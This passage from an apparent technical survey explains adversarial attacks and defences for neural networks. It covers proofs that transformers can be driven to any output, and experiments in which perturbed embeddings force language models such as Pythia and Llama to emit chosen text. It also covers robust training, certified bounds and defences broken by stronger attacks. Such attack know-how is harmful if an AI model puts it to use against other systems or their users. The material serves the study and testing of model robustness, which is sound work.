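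The number of allowed images limits how many different outputs an attacker can choose from. If each input value can change by up to 8 levels in either direction, it can take at most 17 whole-number levels, or about 4.1 bits. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels can therefore carry at most about 615,000 bits, nearly 400 times as many as Fort's 160 labels require. This limit doesn't show which outputs the network can actually produce, because many of the allowed images may lead to the same one.

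## Whether every output has an input that produces it

A network is surjective if every possible output has at least one input that produces it. Whether a network is surjective therefore depends on which outputs we include. For example, the function x² is surjective onto the numbers from 0 upwards but not onto all numbers.

In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab look for network designs that are surjective whatever weights training produces. No design is surjective for every choice of weights, since setting them all to zero makes it fail, so the paper uses a slightly weaker property. A design is almost always surjective if, for all weight settings except a set of zero volume, the outputs that no input produces also have zero volume. For example, a line has zero area in a plane, so a point chosen at random from the plane lands on the line with probability zero.

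The definition is useful only if trained weights behave like a random draw, and training that set some weights to exactly zero could break this assumption. Jiang and Haghtalab consider a related objection, that training tends to produce matrices that map their inputs into fewer dimensions. They reply that such matrices come close to losing a dimension but don't lose it. Inputs can still produce the outputs in that direction, though the inputs may have to be very large.

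### The argument in one dimension

The function g(x) = x + 3 sin x is surjective, meaning that every real number y is the output of some input. The term 3 sin x always lies between −3 and 3, so g(x) is never more than 3 away from x. For the target output 10, this means that g(7) is at most 10 and g(13) is at least 10. The actual values are about 8.97 and 14.26. Because g is continuous, it must equal 10 somewhere between x = 7 and x = 13, and it does so three times, at about 7.36, 9.13 and 11.89. The same argument works for any target y, using the inputs y − 3 and y + 3.

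The argument depends on both the x in g and the limit on the size of the term added to it. Without the x, g would be 3 sin x, which never exceeds 3. If the added term could grow without limit, it might cancel the x, as in x + (−x), which is 0 for every x.

In higher dimensions, an output vector can go around the target instead of through it, so the proof needs another form. The equation g(x) = 10 can be rewritten as x = F(x), where F(x) = 10 − 3 sin x. A solution is therefore a fixed point of F, a number that F maps to itself. F maps every number from 7 to 13 to a number in the same range. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that, in any number of dimensions, every continuous function that maps a solid ball into itself has a fixed point.

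### The proof for a normalised block

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, is a stack of blocks. In most recent models, each block normalises its input, applies some function f to the result and adds the original input back:

g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

Layer normalisation (LN) subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry, then divides the results by their root-mean-square, so (2, 4, 6) and (200, 400, 600) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22). The layer then multiplies each entry by a learned number and adds another. The length of LN(x) stays below a limit set by these learned numbers, however large x is.

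Jiang and Haghtalab prove that g is surjective for every continuous f:

1. The vectors LN(x) all lie in a ball of fixed size. A continuous function is bounded on such a ball, so the length of f(LN(x)) never exceeds some number M.
2. Choose any target y and define F(x) = y − f(LN(x)). The length of F(x) is at most the length of y plus M.
3. Take a ball around zero whose radius R is the length of y plus M plus 1. F sends every point of this ball to another point of the ball.
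4. By Brouwer's theorem, F has a fixed point x*, so x* = y − f(LN(x*)).
5. Moving the last term to the other side gives x* + f(LN(x*)) = y, which means g(x*) = y.

The proof uses only the facts that the normalisation is continuous and that its output is bounded, which are also true of other common types of normalisation. (Layer normalisation would be discontinuous at vectors whose entries are all equal, but real implementations avoid this by adding a small constant before dividing.) The proof holds for every setting of the weights, because f can be any continuous function.

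The same proof works for a sequence of vectors if we treat the sequence as one long vector. The composition of two surjective functions is also surjective, so a stack of normalised blocks can produce every sequence of output vectors.

### Designs that leave outputs out of reach

Without the normalisation and the added input, the usual parts of a transformer can be unable to produce some outputs. In the simplest case, a two-layer ReLU network, if all the weights leading to one output are positive, that output is a constant plus terms that are never negative, so it cannot fall below the constant. Such weight settings have positive volume, so the design is not almost always surjective. The same argument covers GeLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, because it never falls below about −0.17.

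This obstruction is rare in a wide network. With 100 hidden units and random signs, the probability that all the weights leading to a given output are positive is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The result shows that the design does not guarantee surjectivity, but it does not show how often trained networks lack it.

Softmax attention fails to produce every output for a different reason, which is that each output is a weighted average of vectors computed from the current and earlier positions. Suppose the vectors have one entry each and the weights make the second output an average of a₁ and a₂, weighted in proportion to exp(−a₁a₂) and exp(−a₂²). The first output is a₁ itself, so a first output of 1 requires a₁ = 1. As a₂ becomes large, its weight shrinks much faster than a₂ grows, so the second output never exceeds about 1.17 and no input produces the pair (1, 2). Jiang and Haghtalab prove that, in any number of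 dimensions, there is a set of weights with positive volume for which some outputs have no input that produces them.

Retention, a variant of attention without the softmax, is almost always surjective. With one entry per vector, its first output is a constant times a₁³, which takes every value as a₁ varies. Later outputs have the form Mx + Nx³, where M depends on the earlier positions, and they also take every value when N is not zero. The proof for longer vectors also relies on the function changing sign when x does and, for almost all weights, growing without limit in every direction.

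If a network's design doesn't guarantee that it can produce every output, we have to examine its weights, which can be hard even for a small network. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) shows that a two-layer ReLU network with a single output is surjective exactly when, with its biases removed, it gives a positive output for some input and a negative output for another. Without biases, multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so scaling these two inputs produces every positive and every negative output. Adding the biases back changes the output by a limited amount, so it can still be arbitrarily large in either direction.

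A non-zero output is easy to find, but finding one with the opposite sign can be hard. Froese and colleagues show this by turning a known hard problem into a network. Suppose we have a set of points, some pairs of which are joined by lines with positive or negative weights. The problem is to split the points into two groups so that the weights of the lines between the groups add up to more than zero. For three points, the network computes

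w₁₂|x₁ − x₂| + w₁₃|x₁ − x₃| + w₂₃|x₂ − x₃|

where each absolute value takes two ReLUs. Setting x to 1 for one group and 0 for the other gives the total weight between the groups. With weights of 3, −2 and −2, the input (1, 0, 0) gives 1 and the input (0, 0, 1) gives −4, so the network is surjective. With weights of 3, −4 and −4, no split has a positive total and the output never rises above zero.

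For 100 points, there are about 6 × 10²⁹ ways to form the groups. The problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Deciding surjectivity is therefore NP-complete too. This result concerns the worst case, so many networks may still be easy to decide. Froese and colleagues do not settle the question for networks with several outputs, but they suspect it is harder still.

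### Transformers, image generators and a robot

Most GPT-style transformers use normalised blocks, so the theorem applies to them directly. For any sequence of vectors from the last block, some sequence of input vectors produces it. The original transformer normalised after adding the input back, which confined every output to a fixed surface. Jiang and Haghtalab prove a weaker result for one block of this type. They do not extend it to a stack of blocks, because the next block would receive inputs only from that surface.

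A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and changing it in steps. In the deterministic version, each step computes

new x = x + (step size) · v(x, t)

where v is a neural network and t is the current stage of the process. The networks in common use begin with a normalisation, so each step adds x to a bounded continuous function. By the theorem, every possible image has a starting noise that leads to it. The noise normally comes from a bell-shaped distribution, though, and the starting point for a given image may be one that this distribution would practically never produce. An attacker would have to choose the noise directly.

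The third application is a transformer that controls a walking robot. At each step, it takes all observations and actions so far and outputs the next action. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that almost any sequence of actions has a sequence of observations that produces it. They choose a first observation that produces the first action. With those two fixed, the second action depends only on the second observation, so they choose one that produces the second action, and they repeat this for each later action.

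They suggest that a video played to the robot could serve as the chosen observations. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it allows observations of any size in every direction. A pixel has a limited range and a joint sensor can report only certain angles, so the robot's real sensors might not be able to produce the required values.

The theorem has no perturbation budget, so in all three cases the input it guarantees may be far from a given photograph or sentence.

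### Finding the input

Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point without a practical way to find it. Jiang and Haghtalab therefore searched for inputs to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, by gradient descent. They took the output positions one at a time:

1. Set the input vector for the current position to zero.
2. Compute the squared distance between the last layer's output at that position and the output they wanted.
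3. Change the input vector by gradient descent for 200 steps to reduce that distance.
4. Keep the result and move on to the next position.

This works because GPT-2's output at one position does not depend on later inputs, so a later search cannot undo an earlier one. The test covered 20 sentences of up to 37 words from *New York Times* articles published in 2025, long after GPT-2's training, and 25 sequences of up to 50 random words. The search succeeded for all 45 and took about ten seconds per token.

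For this model, finding an input was both possible and easy. But the search could adjust a whole input vector for every word of output, and it was helped by each block adding its input directly to its output. GPT-2 produced the newspaper sentence from these vectors, not in reply to a prompt. The result supports Jiang and Haghtalab's narrower point about copyright, that if someone can choose the input vectors freely, a model's output of a sentence is no evidence that the sentence was in its training data.

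Other researchers search for the input by solving a system of equations. *Inverting Neural Networks* (2026) applies the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm, a standard method for solving non-linear equations, to two image transformers trained to recognise handwritten digits. It also describes how to run some layers backwards, which can yield many inputs for one chosen output.

### Why prompts cannot produce everything

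A user of a language model usually types text and cannot set the input vectors. The model looks up a fixed vector, or embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. The theorem relies on vectors between these embeddings, which do not correspond to any token.

If a model always writes the most likely next token, each prompt has exactly one continuation, so short prompts can produce only a tiny fraction of longer outputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, prompts of ten tokens and 50,000²⁰ possible outputs of twenty tokens. Even if every prompt gave a different output, the prompts would produce only about one in 10⁴⁷ of the possible outputs. This limit holds for any such model, however it was trained.

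But nearly all of those outputs are gibberish, and counting cannot show that any sensible sentence is among the outputs that no prompt produces. A ten-token prompt carries up to 156 bits. If each token of ordinary text carried 5 bits, given the words before it, a twenty-token passage would carry 100 bits, so there would be enough prompts for every ordinary passage of that length. A longer prompt can also include the wanted text with an instruction to repeat it. If the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, any prompt can produce any output, but most outputs have a negligible chance.

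Generating tokens one at a time further limits which outputs an attacker can produce, even if the attacker can choose the prompt's vectors freely. Each normalised block changes the vector at a position by a limited amount, so the whole stack moves it by at most some constant C. If the model's first output vector b₁ becomes its next input, the second output vector b₂ must lie within C of b₁, so the model cannot produce most pairs of vectors. Jiang and Haghtalab prove this for every setting of the weights. An ordinary language model feeds back the embedding of the token it has chosen instead of b₁, so b₂ must lie within C of that embedding. This does not by itself rule out any particular pair of words.

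The difference between vectors and text also matters for activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen vector to its activations. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) examines whether a prompt could have produced the same activations. Prompts produce only isolated points in the space of activations, so adding a random vector to one of these points almost never gives another.

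Researchers usually compute a steering vector by subtracting the average activation for one set of prompts from the average for another, rather than choosing it at random, so the proof has to cover this method. It builds on *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), which showed that different prompts almost surely give different internal states. Mishra and colleagues extend the argument to these steering vectors and show that a steered state almost surely differs from the state any prompt produces. Even if a vector is designed to produce a match at one position, the states almost surely differ at the next. The theorem assumes smooth activation functions such as GeLU.

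The theorem rules out only an exact match between internal states. Two states can differ in the tenth decimal place and still lead to the same words, so the theorem doesn't show that prompts cannot reproduce steered text. The experiments of Mishra and colleagues are more relevant. On three openly available models, they tried to recover a prompt from the steered activations and also tried adding examples to the prompt. The closest prompts gave activations far from the steered ones, and the prompts recovered from the activations did not reproduce the steered answers. A more thorough search might do better, but producing an output by changing the activations directly is weak evidence that a prompt could produce it too.

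### Classes that can never score highest

Sometimes a network cannot produce a label even if its last hidden layer can produce any vector. Let h be that vector and wᵢ the weight vector for class i, so that the logit is Zᵢ = wᵢ · h. Demeter and colleagues showed in 2020 that a class can never have the highest logit if its weight vector lies inside the convex hull of the others, which is the set of all weighted averages of those vectors with non-negative weights.

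If wᵢ is a weighted average of other weight vectors, then Zᵢ is the same weighted average of their logits for every h. An average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers averaged, so some other class always scores at least as high as class i.

Suppose four classes have the weight vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a fifth has (0.2, 0.1). For h = (10, 5), the fifth logit is 2.5 and the first is 10. Making h longer multiplies both logits by the same factor, so the first stays higher. For h in any direction, the fifth logit is at most 0.3 times the highest of the other four, so it can never exceed them all.

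The earlier four-input classifier could not output "dog" for a similar reason. With no negative inputs, the "dog" logit never exceeds the average of the other two logits.

The result changes when each class also has a bias, a constant added to its logit. If the fifth class has a bias of 1 and the others have none, it has the largest logit when h is zero. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) notes that Demeter and colleagues had not considered biases and that their test for unreachable tokens was approximate. It introduces an exact test.

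Language models could have tokens that no input makes the top prediction, because they have far more tokens than dimensions in the last layer. With few dimensions, many weight vectors end up surrounded by others. Each added dimension gives a vector another direction in which it can extend beyond the rest. Demeter and colleagues found that the effect began to fade at around 200 dimensions, and current models have thousands. The 2022 paper's title states that such tokens are rare in practice.

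Jiang and Haghtalab account for this problem. They guarantee that a token can be made the most likely one if its weight vector has a larger dot product with itself than with any other token's weight vector. An attacker then only needs a last-layer vector that points in the same direction as the token's weight vector.

### How much text one input vector can control

A single input vector holds far more information than a token. A vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers holds 32,768 bits, while a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 holds 15.6 bits. By the counting argument, an attacker who controls one such vector could choose at most about 2,100 tokens of arbitrary output. Two studies measured how much of this control attackers have in practice.

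Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, added a perturbation to the embeddings of the first few tokens and tried to make the model continue with a sequence of random tokens. The loss was the average cross-entropy of the target tokens, which Fort minimised with 300 steps of Adam, without penalising the size of the perturbation. The target length at which half of the attempts succeeded grew in proportion to the number of input vectors perturbed. This length shrank proportionally when one perturbation had to work for several texts at once, or when it could change only a fraction of each vector's entries.

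In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed one new vector in front of the input and adjusted it until the model reproduced a chosen text. They tried this with passages from books and sequences of random words, and looked for the longest text on which the model predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly.

The table shows how much text each study could control with one vector. The third column is the number of bits in the vector divided by the number of bits in the output that Fort controlled.

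| Model | Random tokens (Fort) | Input bits per output bit (Fort) | Tokens of random words (Kuratov and colleagues) | Tokens of a book (Kuratov and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 24 | 22 | – | – |
| Pythia-160M | 36 | 22 | 65 | 80 |
| Pythia-410M | 70 | 15 | 72 | 96 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 128 | 16 | 139 | 160 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 105 | 25 | – | 128 |
| Phi-1 | 43 | 49 | – | – |
| Phi-1.5 | 78 | 27 | – | – |
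| Llama-3.2-1B | – | – | 316 | 512 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | – | 792 | 1,568 |

The two studies' results for random text are close on Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, even though the studies used different targets and measures of success. Both found less control over Pythia-2.8B than over the smaller Pythia-1.4B.

Fort explains the results by the ratio of input to output dimensions and describes the number of input bits per output bit as remarkably constant. It stays between 15 and 25 for the Pythia models. But Pythia-1.4B, Phi-1, Phi-1.5 and Llama-3.2-1B all use vectors of 2,048 numbers, and one vector controls three times as many tokens in Pythia-1.4B as in Phi-1, and more still in Llama-3.2-1B. The dimension limits how many tokens an attacker can control, but how close an attacker can get to that limit depends heavily on the model and its training.

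Fort also attacked Pythia-70M through text alone, replacing the first tokens of the input one at a time and trying the whole vocabulary at each position. Forcing one chosen output token took about 12 input tokens, and forcing four took about 33. That is 8 to 12 input bits per output bit, compared with 22 for the attack on embeddings. Text gives much less control than embeddings because a token carries far fewer bits than an embedding, even though each bit has more effect. The minimum by counting is one input bit per output bit, and a better search than Fort's might come closer to it.

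The perturbed vector does not have to be next to the text it controls. In Pythia-70M, placing up to 100 unrelated tokens between the two made no visible difference. With 2,000 tokens, one vector still controlled about eight tokens of output. Fort points out that some systems pass pictures or retrieved documents to a language model as vectors, which would give an attacker more control than typed text does. The attacks on captions and descriptions used pictures in this way, though a picture can produce only the vectors that the image encoder allows.

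Kuratov and colleagues found that the limit depends on how predictable the text is, not on its length. They measured the model's cross-entropy on each text without the added vector. If this was below a threshold specific to the model, the vector could reproduce the text almost perfectly. Above the threshold, the vector reduced the cross-entropy by a roughly constant amount. For Llama-3.1-8B, the reduction averaged 4,866 for books and 4,541 for random words, even though the longest book passage had twice as many tokens. The model could already predict much of the book from the preceding words, so the vector had to supply less information.

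Fan fiction published online after October 2024, too late to be in the models' training data, gave nearly the same figures as the books, so memorisation does not explain the result.

The 99% standard is less strict than the one for Fort's attacks, which had to get every token right. A text of 1,568 tokens could contain 15 errors and still pass. Kuratov and colleagues also gave the model the correct preceding tokens at every position when they measured accuracy, whereas in free writing a single early error might make the rest of the text diverge from the target.

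The number of tokens a model can be made to reproduce grows almost in proportion to the number of input vectors. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 512 tokens from one vector and 7,168 from 16, or 448 per vector.

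## What limits the attack: robust training, proofs and failed searches

A small change to a given photograph may not be enough to make a network output a chosen label, even if some other input produces that label. Designers can prevent small changes from producing more of these labels through adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples computed against its current weights. The most robust image classifiers today all use it.

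### Training against the attack

Mądry and colleagues write the aim of adversarial training as one optimisation problem inside another:

choose θ to minimise the average over (x, y) of [the maximum over allowed δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y)]

The inner problem is an untargeted attack on a fixed network. The outer problem is ordinary training, except that each image counts with the highest loss an attacker could cause. One round of training works as follows:

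1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each image to find a perturbation within the budget that raises the loss.
3. Hold the perturbations fixed and compute how the loss on the altered images depends on each weight.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to lower that loss, then go on to the next batch with new perturbations.

Step 3 ignores how the best perturbation shifts when the weights change. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation theory, justifies this shortcut if the perturbation exactly maximises the loss, because a slight shift in δ then makes no first-order difference to the loss. PGD finds only approximate maxima, so in practice the shortcut is approximate too.

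If the loss were low for every allowed perturbation, no attack within the budget could succeed. Training cannot confirm that the loss is low for all of them, because PGD tries only some.

In the earlier example of animals with a size score and a texture score, suppose an attacker can shift each score by up to 0.2. That is enough to reverse what texture indicates, so the best linear classifier under attack ignores texture. Ignoring texture lowers accuracy on unattacked animals from 98.7% to 84%.

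### The cost in computation and ordinary accuracy

Each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary training step. Training with three PGD steps therefore takes about four times as much computation as ordinary training, and training with ten steps takes about eleven times as much. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) gives this as the reason the method is hard to apply to larger networks and data sets.

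Robust networks also need to be larger. Mądry and colleagues found that a network large enough to classify ordinary images well could be too small to resist strong attacks, because the boundary between classes must be some distance from every image, which makes its shape more complicated.

Adversarial training that takes less compute can now match the early results. On RobustBench, three networks from papers on fast adversarial training have a robust accuracy of 43% to 45% on CIFAR-10, compared with 44% for the network from Mądry and colleagues' paper. The leading network on RobustBench used 300 million synthetic images in training, 6,000 times as many images as the CIFAR-10 training set contains.

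The loss of ordinary accuracy is easy to overlook because papers on robust networks seldom report the same design's accuracy without robust training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, looked up this figure for the 186 robust models on RobustBench. The table gives averages, and its last column uses only the models for which Bunzel found a published accuracy for exactly the same architecture.

| Data set and budget | Ordinary accuracy of robust models | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy lost, same architecture |
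|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points (9 models) |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8 levels | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points (41 models) |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4 levels | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points (30 models) |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8 levels | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points (10 models) |

Bunzel also compares each robust model with the best ordinary classifier of any architecture. This gives much larger gaps, up to 29.5 points on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, but these gaps reflect differences in architecture as well as the effect of robust training.

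Even the figures in the table depend on which ordinarily trained network is used for comparison. For the common WideResNet-28-10 architecture, Bunzel uses an ordinary CIFAR-10 accuracy of 96.0%, while the ordinarily trained copy on RobustBench scores 94.78%. The most robust network of that design scores 92.16%, a loss of 3.8 points from Bunzel's figure or 2.6 from RobustBench's. Many robust networks were also trained on extra images that the ordinary ones lacked, and in those cases the gap understates how much accuracy robust training loses.

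### The best results so far

In April 2026, the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8 levels, was 73.71%. The network that achieved it, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024), labels 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. Progress has slowed since Mądry and colleagues reached 44%. The record rose to about 60% with work from 2019, 66% in 2020 and 71% in 2023, and no network in the top ten is more recent than 2024.

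Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves that relate robust accuracy to network size, amount of data and computation, and the curves level off at about 90%. They also estimated that people would get only about 90% of the attacked images right, because some perturbations within the budget change what such small pictures show. If so, part of the gap between 73.71% and 100% is due to the budget rather than the network.

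For ImageNet, with a budget of 4 levels, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) listed 59.68% as the best accuracy under attack in May 2026. The network was a Swin-L, a large transformer for images, with an ordinary accuracy of 78.62%. The runner-up, another Swin-L, had 59.56%. This gap means little, because the runner-up scored 62.3% in a separate test on 1,000 ImageNet images.

The CIFAR-10 network mislabels 6.32% of unaltered images, and the attack makes it mislabel another 19.97%, so the attack succeeds on 21% of the images that the network had labelled correctly. The corresponding figure for the ImageNet network is 24%. Ordinary networks in the same tables have a robust accuracy of zero, so the attack succeeds on every image.

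### What robust accuracy leaves out

Robust accuracy is measured at a specific budget. It cannot rise as the budget grows, because every perturbation allowed at 8 levels is also allowed at 12. With a budget of half the full range, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. Any classifier gives that grey image a single label, so its robust accuracy on ten equally common classes is at most 10%. The leaderboard does not show how quickly a network's robust accuracy falls from 73.71% to that level as the budget grows.

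It also applies to only one norm. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so changing all of them by 8 levels gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 1.74, far outside the L2 budget of 0.5 in the table above. An attacker with that L2 budget can instead change a single value by 127 levels, which exceeds the L∞ budget. A network trained against one set of perturbations has therefore not been trained on the worst perturbations in the other set.

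Changes that nobody designed as attacks can also fall outside the set of perturbations a network was trained to resist. Croce and colleagues added heavy fog to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. An ordinary network labelled 74.4% of them correctly, while three networks trained to resist L∞ perturbations labelled 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, and they note that such training helps on average over many kinds of image corruption.

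For chosen outputs, the most important limitation of the RobustBench leaderboard is that its attacks are untargeted, so an image counts as broken if any wrong label appears. Part of AutoAttack aims at particular classes, but only as a way of finding some error. Reaching one particular label is harder, and the published figures put limits on how much harder. If AutoAttack found every vulnerable image for the best CIFAR-10 network, an attacker with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target would succeed on between 2.4% and 21% of the correctly labelled images. The low figure assumes that each vulnerable image can reach only one of the nine wrong classes, and the high figure assumes that each can reach all nine. For ImageNet, with 999 wrong classes, the same reasoning gives a range of 0.02% to 24%.

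Robust accuracy also doesn't measure whether a network draws the boundaries between classes where people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, looked for images on which two robust ImageNet networks disagree. They gave the first network a target class A and the second a different class B, and minimised

loss = −log p₁(A given x) − log p₂(B given x)

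The search had no perturbation budget. It adjusted the inputs of BigGAN, a network that generates pictures, so the results looked more like photographs than noise. It also used no gradients, so hiding them would not have blocked it. Four networks and eight classes gave 336 combinations of networks and targets, and Reznik and colleagues found at least three suitable images for every combination, though a few needed extra runs.

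They then asked 60 people to choose between A and B for each image. Each network agreed with individual participants 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority of the other participants agreed with them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. We can learn little from the first range because the average over the four networks has to be about 50%. The two networks disagree on every image and each participant has to pick one of the two labels, so exactly one network matches each answer. The range does show that none of the four networks was clearly closer to people than the others.

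A better test used 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the images. These networks agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. So if there is no limit on how much an image can be changed, an attacker can make a robust network give a chosen label to a picture that most people would call something else.

### Upper and lower limits

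AutoAttack may miss adversarial examples that a better search would find, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, as Salvatore and colleagues point out. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues on 50 CIFAR-10 images, stronger attacks lowered this bound. The network labelled 46 of the unaltered images correctly. It labelled 29 correctly after an ordinary PGD attack, 27 after Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, and 26 when the DLR loss was added.

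A lower bound requires a proof. One method passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If every pixel stays within 8 levels of its original value, each unit in the first layer must stay within a range that we can calculate. From those ranges we can calculate the ranges for each later layer, up to the logits. If the lowest possible "cat" logit is higher than the highest possible value of every other logit, no allowed perturbation can change the label.

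The calculated ranges are usually too wide, because the method doesn't track how units depend on each other. If u lies between 0 and 1, the method gives a range of −1 to 1 for u − u, which is always 0. Such errors build up over the layers, so designers have to train a network to keep its ranges narrow.

RobustBench lists one network of this kind, a five-layer network from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. The network is proved robust on 32.24% of the test images, and it still labels 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack. Its true robust accuracy lies between these figures, so AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for at most 0.4% of the images. But the network's ordinary accuracy is only 44.73%, less than half that of the leading networks.

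### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for networks of any size, because it uses only the network's outputs. Cohen and colleagues published the standard form of the guarantee in 2019. The system makes many noisy copies of the input, runs the network on each and returns the most common label. The noise added to each input value is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

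Suppose a noisy copy of x gets the label "cat" with probability p, which is greater than one half. The smoothed system then returns "cat" for every input within an L2 distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed value falls with probability p. This distance is the certified radius. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.32. With p = 0.99, it is 0.58.

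The formula assumes the worst network consistent with the one thing we know, that 90% of the noisy copies are labelled "cat". In that network, the share of "cat" labels falls as fast as possible when the input moves, because the boundary is flat, at right angles to the movement, and 1.28 standard deviations of the noise away. An attacker who moves the input by 0.2 covers 0.8 standard deviations, which leaves 0.48, so at least 68% of the copies are still labelled "cat". At a distance of 0.32 the input reaches the boundary and the share falls to one half. Any other network that labels 90% of the original copies "cat" keeps at least as large a share at each distance.

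Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the system estimates it from samples and uses a cautious lower limit. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the label "cat", we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993. The certified radius is then 0.62. More samples would raise the radius only slowly.

Within the radius, no loss function and no search can produce a different label, whether the attacker wants a particular one or not. But the guarantee has limits:

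- It applies to the system that takes the vote, and the network inside it may still be easy to fool.
- It shows that the label stays the same, which is no help if the label was wrong to begin with.
- It covers L2 perturbations, and it is weak for the L∞ budgets in common use.

The guarantee is weak under L∞ because an image has so many input values. A radius of 0.32 covers every perturbation of up to 1.5 brightness levels per value on a CIFAR-10 image, and up to 0.2 levels on an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels. Covering the usual 8 levels on CIFAR-10 would take a radius of 1.74. With σ = 0.25, the network would have to misclassify no more than about two in a trillion noisy copies, and checking that would take trillions of samples. With σ = 1, a p of 0.96 would be enough, but the noise's standard deviation would equal the whole range from black to white, which hides most of the picture.

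### Why a failed search proves nothing

Most defences come without a proof. Their evidence is that known attacks fail, and that can happen even when adversarial examples are everywhere.

Defensive distillation is the standard example of a defense that failed against stronger attacks. The designer trains a network whose softmax divides every logit by a constant T, called the temperature. The designer then trains a second network with the same architecture to reproduce the first one's probabilities, again dividing the logits by T, and sets T back to 1 when using the second network. According to Carlini and Wagner, defensive distillation cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their own attacks, which used a loss based on logits, succeeded on 100% of the images.

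Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, explain why the earlier attacks failed. During training, the network learns to produce larger logits to compensate for the division by T. With T = 30, a network that would otherwise give logits of 4, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "ship" learns to give about 120, 30 and 0. When T is set back to 1, the gradient of the untargeted cross-entropy practically disappears, as it did for the logits of 40, 1 and 0 in the earlier table, but the distance to the boundary stays the same.

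This effect is called gradient masking. The defence removes the information that the search relies on but leaves the adversarial examples in place. Masking can be specific to one loss. Katzir and Elovici show that a simple targeted attack gets past distillation, because the gradient of the target's cross-entropy does not vanish when the network is confident in another class. They illustrate this with two-class networks, where the only wrong label is the target. Targeted and untargeted attacks then succeed on the same inputs, but distillation stops only the untargeted attack.

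Carlini and Wagner had found that an older targeted attack with cross-entropy also failed on distilled networks. The two results may differ because the programs computed the logarithm differently. If a program rounds the target's probability to zero before taking the logarithm, the result is undefined. Computing the logarithm directly from the logits avoids this problem.

Katzir and Elovici argue that blocking targeted attacks would require removing the gradients a network needs to learn, so no trainable network could be safe. This conclusion holds only for defences that remove gradients. Adversarial training moves the decision boundaries and leaves the gradients usable, yet attacks with full access to those gradients still fail on most images.

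Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to resist white-box attacks but offered no proof. They found that seven relied on masked gradients, and their new attacks broke six of these completely and the other partly. One of their techniques handles operations with no useful gradient, such as rounding. The attacker runs the real operation when computing the output, but uses a smooth approximation of it when computing the gradient.

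Because of this history, Croce and colleagues accept a defence on RobustBench only if its gradients are generally not zero, its output is not random and it runs no optimisation while classifying. They say that defences that break these rules often only make gradient attacks harder, unless they come with a proof, as randomised smoothing does. Even so, four published defences on the list have a robust accuracy of between 0% and 1.35% under AutoAttack.

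AutoAttack's figures aren't final, even under the rules. In three entries near the top of the CIFAR-10 table, researchers added a defence to an already robust network. MeanSparse removes small variations in a network's internal features, and the neural ODE method adds a block that computes its output by solving a differential equation. For each entry, the table compares AutoAttack's result with that of the best known attack.

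| Added defence | Network without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, first network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, second network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

All three defences seemed to raise robust accuracy by 1 to 5 points, but under better attacks the gains disappeared and each defended network scored below the original. For the neural ODE block, the better attack computed its perturbations on the original network and relied on transfer. For MeanSparse, it used the smooth replacement just described. The lower scores don't necessarily mean that the defences did harm, since the original networks might also lose a point or two to an attack designed for them.

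### Evaluating defences of current models

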